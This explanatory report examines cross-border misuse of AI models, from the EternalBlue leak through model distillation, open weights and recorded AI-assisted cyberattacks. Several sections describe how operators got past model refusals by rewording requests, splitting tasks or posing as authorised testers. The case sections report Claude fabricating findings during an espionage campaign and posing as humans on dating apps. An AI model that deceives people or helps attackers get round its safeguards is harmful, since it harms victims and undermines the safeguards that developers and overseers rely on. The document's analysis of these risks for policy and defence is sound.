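# Cross-border misuse of AI models and the case for international coordination on safety

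## What cross-border misuse is, and the argument it has prompted

Cross-border misuse of an AI model is the deliberate use of the model to harm people or institutions outside the country where its developer built it. A company in one country builds the model, someone in a second runs it, and the victims may live in a third. Many governments and researchers conclude that the safety of AI models cannot be left to each country alone. Cross-border misuse of technology is older than AI models, and its best-known example is EternalBlue, a piece of American attack software.

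### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is an exploit, meaning code that uses a software flaw to get into a computer. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence, wrote it to target a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files over a network. According to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a Washington Post report from May 2017, the agency used the exploit for more than five years, and one former employee compared the intelligence haul to "fishing with dynamite". Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but they kept it secret.

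Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers got hold of the agency's tools and began to publish them in August 2016. After the NSA learned of the theft, it warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers put EternalBlue online. Even a novice could use it because it was a finished tool, not just a description of the flaw.

The WannaCry ransomware began spreading on 12 May 2017, encrypting victims' files and demanding payment to unlock them. Its makers had combined EternalBlue with code that spread it from machine to machine. It hit British hospitals, Russia's Interior Ministry and tax offices in Brazil. In a September 2018 announcement, *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks*, the US Justice Department attributed the attack to hackers working for the North Korean government and said it had damaged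 hundreds of thousands of computers.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers distributed it through Ukrainian tax accounting software, and it spread around the world. In the Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, from October 2020, US prosecutors blamed officers of Russian military intelligence and counted nearly $1 billion in losses at three victims alone. One of them, a hospital network in Pennsylvania, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites estimates of the worldwide cost as high as $10 billion.

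Not all of that damage traces back to the NSA. *Petya Ransomware*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that NotPetya had several ways of spreading, and that stolen Windows passwords usually worked better than EternalBlue. Both attacks also came after the patch. Many computers did not have it yet, as Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, pointed out two days after WannaCry in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017). Still, the NSA built EternalBlue, hackers working for two other governments used it, and much of the harm fell on countries that had no part in building or using it.

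### How an AI model differs from a leaked exploit

An exploit becomes less useful as people patch the flaw it targets. The March 2017 update protected a computer from EternalBlue, no matter who had the exploit. But an AI model that is good at hacking can look for new flaws after software makers fix the ones it has found. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) connects the 2017 attacks to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic reported that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In spring 2026, the company released it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own systems. These were 12 partners, mostly US technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations.

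The comparison is also imperfect because AI models have many legitimate uses. The NSA wrote EternalBlue to break into computers, and it is good for little else. A model that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the people who maintain the software, and it can draft letters or check homework. Smith likened the NSA's loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military (Fortune, 2017). Unlike missiles, AI models are used in hospitals, which is one reason governments cannot just lock them away.

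A model of this kind is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, the model processes vast amounts of text and other data while software adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts mandated by governments, puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the finished weights are a file, which can be copied for almost nothing.

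A company's control over how its model is used depends heavily on who holds the weights. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that belong to the developer or a cloud company, and users send in requests and get back answers. The company can monitor requests, close an account or change the model for everyone overnight. Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malware that contacts a hosted AI service while it runs, to get fresh code that antivirus programs will not recognise. The malware stops working when the provider suspends the attacker's account.

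The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file. Anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer sees none of this. Researchers with little money and people whose languages the big companies neglect gain a lot from such releases. But a release can't be undone, because existing copies keep working even if a website takes the file down.

Safeguards are the measures developers use to prevent harmful use. Some are built into the model's weights, as when the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests or leaves dangerous material out of the training data. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and checks on who is opening an account. None of these is foolproof. Users get past refusals by rewording a request or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking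 pieces. Open-weight models lose the outside safeguards entirely, because an operator who runs one on their own computer has no reason to install them, and a modest amount of further training can undo the refusals. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an operator who avoids hosted models gives up little capability.

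### The three positions, and some hard cases

Every case of cross-border misuse involves three roles. The developer state is the country whose law governs the company that built the model. The operator is the person, group or government service that uses the model for an attack. The target state is the country where the harm occurs. If the same terms are applied to the exploit used in WannaCry, the United States was the developer state, a North Korean hacking group was the operator, and Britain was one of many target states.

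There are few developer states, but any country with computers can be a target state. US developers made about 64% of the notable AI models of 2024 and Chinese developers made about 24%, according to a count that Bengio and colleagues reproduce.

Under this definition, misuse is cross-border if somebody meant to do harm and the harm falls outside the developer state, wherever the operator is. Someone in Lagos who uses an American model to defraud people there is therefore engaged in cross-border misuse, even though only the model crossed a border.

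It is also cross-border misuse when a government uses a foreign model against its own citizens. Remedies negotiated between governments fit this case badly, because the government representing the victims would be the one that harmed them.

A state may also use its own country's model abroad. The developer state and the operator's state are then the same, as they were when only the NSA had EternalBlue. This is also cross-border misuse, at least when the use is harmful, but governments will disagree about which uses are harmful. Former NSA officials, for example, defended EternalBlue as a tool of legitimate foreign intelligence. A rule that made companies more careful about safeguards would not stop a government that attacks on purpose, so preventing these attacks depends on the government restraining itself.

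An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. If an agent breaks into a foreign system without anyone intending it to, that is an accident, which the definition of misuse excludes. But the affected country may be unable to tell for weeks whether the break-in was intended, and it needs much the same warning from the developer either way.

Misuse requires an intent to do harm, but not an intent to harm each victim. The Russian officers who released NotPetya set out to do damage, so nobody needs to show that they had in mind the Pennsylvania hospital it hit.

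### The argument in five premises

The case for international agreement on model safety can take many forms. Stripped down, it has five premises:

1. An operator in one country can use abilities that a company built in a second country to attack people in a third.
2. Such use adds serious harm to what attackers could do anyway.
3. The developer state bears only part of that harm, and so takes too little care.
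4. No country can close the gap alone.
5. States can agree on measures that each has reason to keep and that each can check.

The conclusion is that model safety is partly a matter for international agreement.

Premise 2 concerns uplift, the additional harm that a model enables an operator to do. Criminals were extorting money from hospitals long before they had language models. If a gang uses a model to do only what it would have done with its old tools, better safeguards will prevent very little harm, and it hardly matters which government requires them.

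Premise 3 is about incentives. Economists use the word externality for a cost that falls on others and that the decision-maker therefore ignores. Bengio and colleagues apply the idea to companies, arguing that a developer has less reason to spend money on preventing harms that fall on third parties or are hard to trace. The argument for agreement applies the same reasoning to states. The developer state gets the tax revenue and the strategic advantage, even when the victim of a ransomware attack is a clinic on another continent. Developer states can be harmed too. WannaCry mostly spared American systems, but NotPetya did not. A government that expects some of the harm to fall at home has some reason to be careful, but premise 3 holds that it will take too few precautions.

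The argument has to rule out two possibilities that would make premise 4 false. A target state might be able to protect itself with better defences, whatever the developers do. Or a developer state might solve the problem at the source with rules for its own companies. But strict American safeguards achieve little if the operator can get the same help from a Chinese open-weight model, and the reverse is also true.

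Even if the first four premises hold, they show only that governments would be better off with an agreement, and many agreements that would benefit everyone are never made. The argument therefore also depends on premise 5, which sets demanding conditions. Each state must have its own reasons to comply and a way to check whether a rival is complying, even though the rival has secrets to protect.

Because the conclusion includes the word "partly", someone can accept the whole argument and still think that companies and national regulators should do most of the work. They also need not support a world regulator or a halt to development. Two governments that agreed on how to test models for dangerous abilities, and kept to that agreement, would already be acting on the conclusion.

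### Who argues this way

An early version of the argument followed the 2017 attacks. After WannaCry, Smith renewed his call for a "Digital Geneva Convention", as SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Warns Governments Against Exploit Stockpiling* reported, and he criticised governments for hoarding software flaws they could not keep safe. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, gave the standard reply when he told the Washington Post that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". The two positions are closer than they look, because Ledgett objected to giving something up alone and a convention would bind both sides.

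Scott Singer (2026) makes the case for coordination on AI most concisely in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, which the Carnegie Endowment, a US foreign-policy institute, published the day before the two presidents met in Beijing in May. Singer writes that a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can cause catastrophe anywhere, and that there are forms of misuse neither government can contain alone. He recommends a modest step, in which the two countries compare methods for testing models for extreme risks but withhold details that would help an attacker. He rejects any deal that trades American chips for Chinese safety promises, and he thinks a grand bargain is neither realistic nor desirable.

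Singer is optimistic because China has changed. When the two governments held their first talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. Since then, Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, with results that an Anthropic co-founder described as similar to his company's. This is some evidence that both sides see the same danger, but not yet evidence that either would keep a promise about it.

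Support also comes from China. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by a mainly Chinese team with contributors from Europe and elsewhere, calls for countries to coordinate their model evaluations, their checks on safety commitments and their response to incidents, because the risks spread across borders. Of the 24 countries whose readiness the team assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report does not cover military uses, which make up a good part of what rival states fear from each other, and the team notes that it does not represent any country's position.

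Bengio and colleagues are more guarded. They observe that an AI system can cause harm outside the country where it was built or trained, and that without strong coordination governments will find it harder to deal with cross-border externalities or with firms that move to wherever the rules are loosest. But they also note that coordination limits sovereignty, leaves less room to try out different rules, and can take years of negotiation between countries that want different things. They make no policy recommendations, so they support several premises of the case for international coordination without endorsing it.

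After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 scientists, company researchers and officials from 13 countries contributed to a joint list of safety research priorities. They argued that misuse that starts in one place can do harm anywhere, so even competitors gain by sharing some safety research, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. They singled out open-weight models as a shared interest of all countries, because a released model spreads internationally and nobody can take it back.

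Premise 4 matters most for countries that build no leading models. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that even well-governed states remain exposed because their data, infrastructure and supply chains are connected to those of other countries. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, advises these middle powers to work together, because aligning with Washington or Beijing would not guarantee them access to the best models in a crisis. It recommends sharing warnings, setting up rapid-response teams that can cross borders, and opening backchannels in places like Switzerland or Singapore in case the American and Chinese governments stop talking.

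## How a model's abilities pass from one country to another

Premise 1 is that operators can attack with models built abroad. This basic claim is easy to defend, because almost anyone with a credit card and an internet connection can use a foreign model. It is harder to establish how much of a model's ability crosses the border, and whether anyone can detect or reverse the transfer.

### Foreign accounts and stolen access

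When someone abroad uses a hosted model through an ordinary account, only the model's answers cross the border. The user pays a subscription or a small fee per request. The developer can monitor the traffic and close the account, but cannot recover code or advice the user already has.

Monitoring does not always help. Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the usage rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The man claimed he had permission to test the companies' security, and whenever a model objected, he toned down the wording and repeated the claim. Investigators learned his name because he had edited his CV on the server he was attacking from. Professional security testers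 send much the same requests, so, as Uren points out, a developer can't judge them without knowing who is asking.

Identity checks and country bans have created a trade in access. Anthropic does not support accounts in China, Russia or Iran. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes "transfer stations", resale services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards. Other operators steal API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. One extortion gang used a stolen key for about three weeks and broke into a French retail chain during that time. The developer can still see requests made through these accounts and keys, but they appear under the wrong name. Closing the accounts works only for a while. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba,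 the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

Some people use a foreign model without knowing it. According to Anthropic, the Beijing company Moonshot AI silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did the same to some of its users, including someone working with data from a Russian defence agency. An American model therefore handled Russian defence data even though its developer bans Russian accounts.

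### Distillation

An account gives its holder answers. Distillation turns a large number of answers into an ability that no longer depends on the account. A developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher:

1. The developer assembles a large set of tasks, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. The most useful replies include the teacher's reasoning, meaning the working it writes out before it answers.
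3. It discards bad replies, often by having a model grade them.
4. It trains the student on the rest. For each task, the software calculates how probable the student's weights make each successive word of the teacher's reply, then adjusts the weights to make those words more probable.

After training on enough examples, the student model gives replies like the teacher's, even on tasks the examples didn't cover. This doesn't require copying the teacher's weights, and the student can be much smaller.

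Distillation is common. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that the big companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series, and that academics distil company models for research. The American complaint is that Chinese companies covertly distil competitors' models on an industrial scale, even though those competitors forbid it.

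On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They also said Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of output from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top generally available model at the time.

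Anthropic's report from the same month accuses seven Chinese companies and gives exchange counts for five. An exchange is one request and its reply.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
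| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. Some exchanges also served other purposes, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges from one ten-day period to clean up replies it had already collected. The other two companies are SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which Anthropic believes set up a resale service behind a shell company to collect such conversations. Fox News reported that Anthropic's first disclosure, in February, covered about 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges.

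The Chinese government rejected the advisory. Its foreign ministry told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", and ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the news agency.

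Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and identified them from its own records. In their advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before either of those existed, so the list makes sense only if it covers later versions of DeepSeek's models. The broad charge is probably true, because Anthropic gives specific details about the methods and the number of accounts used, and OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation attempts. It is much less certain how much distillation contributed to the accused models' abilities.

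Anthropic's experiments suggest that a model distilled from a leading one could help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the saved exchanges used to train it contained little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning carries over from one field to another. Distillation does not transfer the leading model's safeguards.

But a student model can't learn from replies that the teacher refuses to give. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may be why Kimi K3 was weak at writing exploits. This is only a hypothesis, but one of Anthropic's cases fits it. Zhipu's researchers tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. If that is typical,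 how much a distiller can get depends on the least protected of the leading models.

Distillation costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. If the teacher model's developer notices the unusual traffic, it can ban accounts or make future replies less useful for training, as Anthropic does by showing a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, but it can't take back replies the other company has already saved.

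### Published and stolen weights

When the student's developer publishes its weights, as Moonshot and Z.ai do, anyone in any country can download the whole model for free, and the developer can't take it back. Users can also remove the safeguards, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted when it assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Both Chinese developers have shown some caution. Z.ai delayed the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot removed security-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training set before publishing the weights in November 2026. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it then compared the published model with a version trained on the full data. Both versions had to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux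 kernel. Within three attempts, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the published one 81.0%. The filtering probably had so little effect because writing exploits depends largely on programming skill, and Moonshot had kept the general coding data.

A thief who stole unpublished weights would get the model's full current abilities without the developer's filters and monitoring. The size of the file is unlikely to stop a capable intelligence service. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, so a copy takes 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. The criminals in one of Anthropic's cases took more than a terabyte from a technology company. Getting into a leading developer's network is harder than copying the file, and distillation through fake accounts is an easier way to get some of the same benefit.

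The best-known case of model weights getting out so far is the leak of a much weaker model, Meta's first Llama. In March 2023 someone posted it online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. Meta found out because the leak was public. A government that stole weights would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. Even if the developer noticed, it would have no fix comparable to the patch that limited the damage from EternalBlue.

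### Agent software and attack methods

To attack a network, a model needs a harness, which is software that gives it a goal, runs the commands it proposes and returns the results. A harness is ordinary code that is easy to copy, and it often works with models from several companies. Moonshot, for instance, ran most of its published tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro inside Claude Code, Anthropic's harness.

Methods spread in the same way. In November 2025 Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had organised AI agents to carry out attacks with little human help. By September 2026 it had found this method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and free tools now reproduce much of the setup. Developers cannot see when someone downloads such a tool, and nobody can withdraw it.

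Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model alone understates the risk, because the danger comes from the model, the harness and the tools together. Booz Allen is probably right on this point, although it is a defence contractor with an interest in alarming its customers. A harness does little with a weak model, but once attackers have a good harness, they can use each new model as soon as someone publishes it.

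### How far downloadable models trail

The best open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind the best hosted ones at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, published that estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

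AISI tested GLM-5.2 in two ways. On 70 short tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code, it matched hosted models that were four months older. On cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because there were fewer ranges than tasks.

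The gap was an open question in June, when Uren discussed an independent evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi 2.5. Kimi 2.5 came out in late January, about two months after Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. The evaluators found it competitive with both on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren concluded that open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos pointless.

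This was premature, because Kimi K3, which followed in July, still had the same weakness, as UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed. The two institutes tested it on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security testing company Irregular, reports a similar split. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025, but it solved none of the harder tasks, which involve open-ended research on real targets.

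In the newest result, from 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's latest open-weight model performs about as well as a restricted Anthropic model from June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the scores. On a small simulated corporate network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, this is a tie. AISI thinks the gap between hosted and downloadable models has stayed about the same since July, so both have become more dangerous at about the same pace.

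Epoch AI, a research group, gets a similar figure by combining many cyber tests into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases this figure on GLM-5.3. Across all abilities, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, which suggests open-weight models are a little further behind in hacking than in general. A single test can give a very different result. When Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 on finding and confirming flaws in source code, the model scored 84.5%, just above Mythos 5 at 83.8%.

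For an attacker, the practical gap may be smaller than any of these figures. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks.

### One ability, from April to July 2026

Researchers can date the spread of a single ability fairly closely. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who starts with a foothold in the network must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

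In April 2026, the restricted Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. By 23 July, four publicly available hosted models had also completed the range, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, reached step 11 on average. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the range in one of ten attempts.

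Less than four months after the restricted model succeeded, Kimi K3, which could sometimes do the same, was due to become free to download. It was less reliable, and its one success in ten could largely be luck. The dates also do not prove that Moonshot got the ability from Anthropic. The US agencies' claim about Fable 5 supports that explanation, but Moonshot has also reported that its models' hacking skills grew as it gave them more general training. Either way, operators who download Kimi K3 get the ability, and those outside China get it from a foreign model.

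### Computing power, skill and restricted access

One objection to premise 1 is that downloading a model for free does not give an attacker a working tool, because strong models need scarce chips. Even with its parameters compressed to half a byte each, Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times as much as a 16-gigabyte laptop has. But an operator can rent the machines or pay a company that hosts open-weight models. At the developers' list prices, a long run on one of AISI's ranges costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in the December tests cost about $42. Renting would again allow a company to monitor the traffic, but it would be a hosting company in a country the operator chooses, and it may know nothing about the model's dangers.

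Lack of skill is a more serious obstacle. Even Uren conceded in June that attackers could not simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, and that the benefit went mainly to experts. He thought the man in Addis Ababa could have done as well with Qwen 3.6, a model that runs on the user's own machine, but nobody had tested this. Kimi K3 has since completed an entire simulated attack unaided, though the network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way through. AISI warns that success on its ranges does not show that a model could compromise a well-defended network. For now, a beginner with a downloaded model mostly endangers weakly defended targets. But intelligence services and organised criminals already have the skill, and premise 1 requires only that some operators can use what they download.

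The other objection is that the most dangerous models are the hardest to get. Anthropic set its own limits on Mythos Preview, and in June the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Mythos altogether. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. The objection has some merit. Neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro could complete AISI's most difficult range, but two newer OpenAI models have, so the best hosted models can still do things that no open-weight model has matched.

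However, restriction by one company works only until another offers a similar model. Epoch AI cites sceptics who noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same spring, equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that its launch caused no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is a reason to doubt how much harm the ability does (premise 2), but it does not show that the ability stayed with one company. Restricting the best models gives defenders some months to prepare. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that the abilities of today's best hosted models will probably reach open-weight models in 2027.

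## What the recorded attacks show

Operators can get hold of foreign models. Premise 2 is that they also use these models to do serious harm that they could not have done otherwise. Most of the evidence for this consists of reports by AI companies and security firms about particular attacks. There are also a few counts of attacks and attackers, and a controlled experiment in biology.

The table lists the main cases from September 2025 to August 2026. GTG-20006 is a code that Anthropic gave to a group it tracks.

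| Case | Where the model was built | Operator | Who was hit | What the AI did | Who noticed | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, September 2025 | US (Claude) | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 organisations in several countries | 80–90% of the hands-on work | Anthropic | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| GTG-20006, reported September 2026 | US (Claude) | Russian-speaking group with suspected state ties | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Work at every stage, on targets that people chose | Anthropic | Anthropic cut off its use of Claude |
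| Phone surveillance in Mali, reported September 2026 | US (Claude), then a local model | Consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Users of about 25 million SIM cards in Mali | Most of the software engineering | Anthropic | Nobody: the ban did not reach the finished system |
| Attacks on European politics, spring 2026 | US (Claude) | One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, of which at least 14 were breached | Scouting, tool-building and code review | Anthropic | Anthropic disrupted the campaign |
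| Attacks on governments and finance, found June 2026 | US (Claude) and China (DeepSeek) | Chinese operators | Government bodies in Asia, financial firms on three continents | Help with tools and fake web pages | Hunt.io, a security firm | Not reported |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Unknown | Suspected Chinese group | Taiwanese government agencies | Nearly everything after set-up (Dream), or part of a mix with manual work (the ministry) | Taiwan's monitoring units and Dream, a security firm | Not reported |
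| Groups tracked by TeamT5, reported August 2026 | Mostly China (DeepSeek and others) | Chinese state-affiliated groups | Targets abroad, including Taiwanese companies | Routine tasks and malicious software | TeamT5, a security firm | Not reported |

### Attacks with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to try to break into technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It judged the group to be Chinese and state-sponsored. The group attacked roughly 30 targets and got into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

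People picked the targets and approved the major steps, and Claude did most of the rest. In one kind of database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours while a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. The 80–90% in the table is Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work Claude did, not how much of the success was due to it. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that did not work. The operators therefore had to check its results.

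The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms who were running authorised tests. The persistence of their activity eventually led to their detection, and Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as it found them. The bans may not have ended every intrusion, because closing a Claude account does not remove anyone from a victim's network, and there were signs that the operators had already passed their access on to other teams.

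The Russian-linked group, GTG-20006, sought military and diplomatic secrets. Anthropic connects it to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group took email from at least eight organisations and copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Its AI agents checked whether security products were detecting its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected.

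In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build a system that monitors all three of the country's mobile networks for the state intelligence service, a job that would normally take a team of engineers. The system writes a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the legal authorisation step removed. By the time Anthropic banned the consultant's account, the intelligence service was running the system on its own computers with a local model. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented that Malian security services detain and abduct opposition figures and journalists.

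Private operators also did damage on a large scale. The French-speaking activist used Claude for free with stolen API keys. With data from the 14 breached organisations and from earlier leaks, the activist built a search engine for looking up, by name, people linked to a political movement. Criminals connected to ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A Chinese app studio had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Anthropic found that in two weeks of April 2026 these characters sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to humans.

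### Attacks with Chinese or unidentified models

The attack on Taiwan is the best-known case in which no AI developer raised the alarm. Dream, an Israeli company, found the attackers' working files in an online archive and published its account on 12 August 2026. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that over four days in early July, up to eight AI agents at a time mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The agents then scanned the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies for weaknesses, but no one has reported that they did more to those targets.

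Accounts differ on how much the agents did alone. Taipei Times (2026) described the attack as fully autonomous, while Dream called it "near-autonomous". Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack the day after Dream published, but described a mix of manual work and AI assistance (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). Dream's account partly supports the ministry's, since the company stressed that a system like this takes careful adjustment and "more work than 'just' running a model" (CyberScoop, *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*). A skilled person did that work, even if the agents needed little help afterwards.

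Dream could not tell which model the attackers had used. The two programs that ran the agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, are open source, which may be why some news reports say the model was too. The attackers' messages were in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but the ministry did not name a country. The case counts as cross-border misuse unless the model's developer was Taiwanese.

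Nobody seems to have stopped the attackers. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* reported that the ministry's monitoring units detected the attacks in July and that a government institute began sending alerts on July 20. If Lee's dates are right, the agents had finished by then.

Some operators combine models from different countries. In June 2026, researchers at Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong with the logs and stolen files of Chinese operators who used both Claude Code and DeepSeek. If Anthropic had blocked their access to Claude Code, they would still have had DeepSeek. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), the operators had taken employee data from a Thai government system and broken into the system that handles Afghan citizens' complaints. They also attacked Taiwanese companies, including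 a chemical manufacturer and a telecoms firm.

The broadest claim about Chinese models comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began handing work to DeepSeek and other open-weight models. The groups used the models to write malicious software and to do tedious jobs such as collecting the addresses of possible targets. Bloomberg first published the story in August 2026, and NDTV carried it as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

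These groups did not choose the most capable models. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said they liked DeepSeek because it was fairly powerful and had few safeguards, whereas Western models took more effort to trick. The researchers had recorded no attacks with the stronger Kimi K3, which they thought cost too much for hackers to run. Tests of the best open-weight model are therefore little help in working out what attackers are using in a given month, because their choice also depends on price and how much a model refuses.

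### Counts of attackers and attacks

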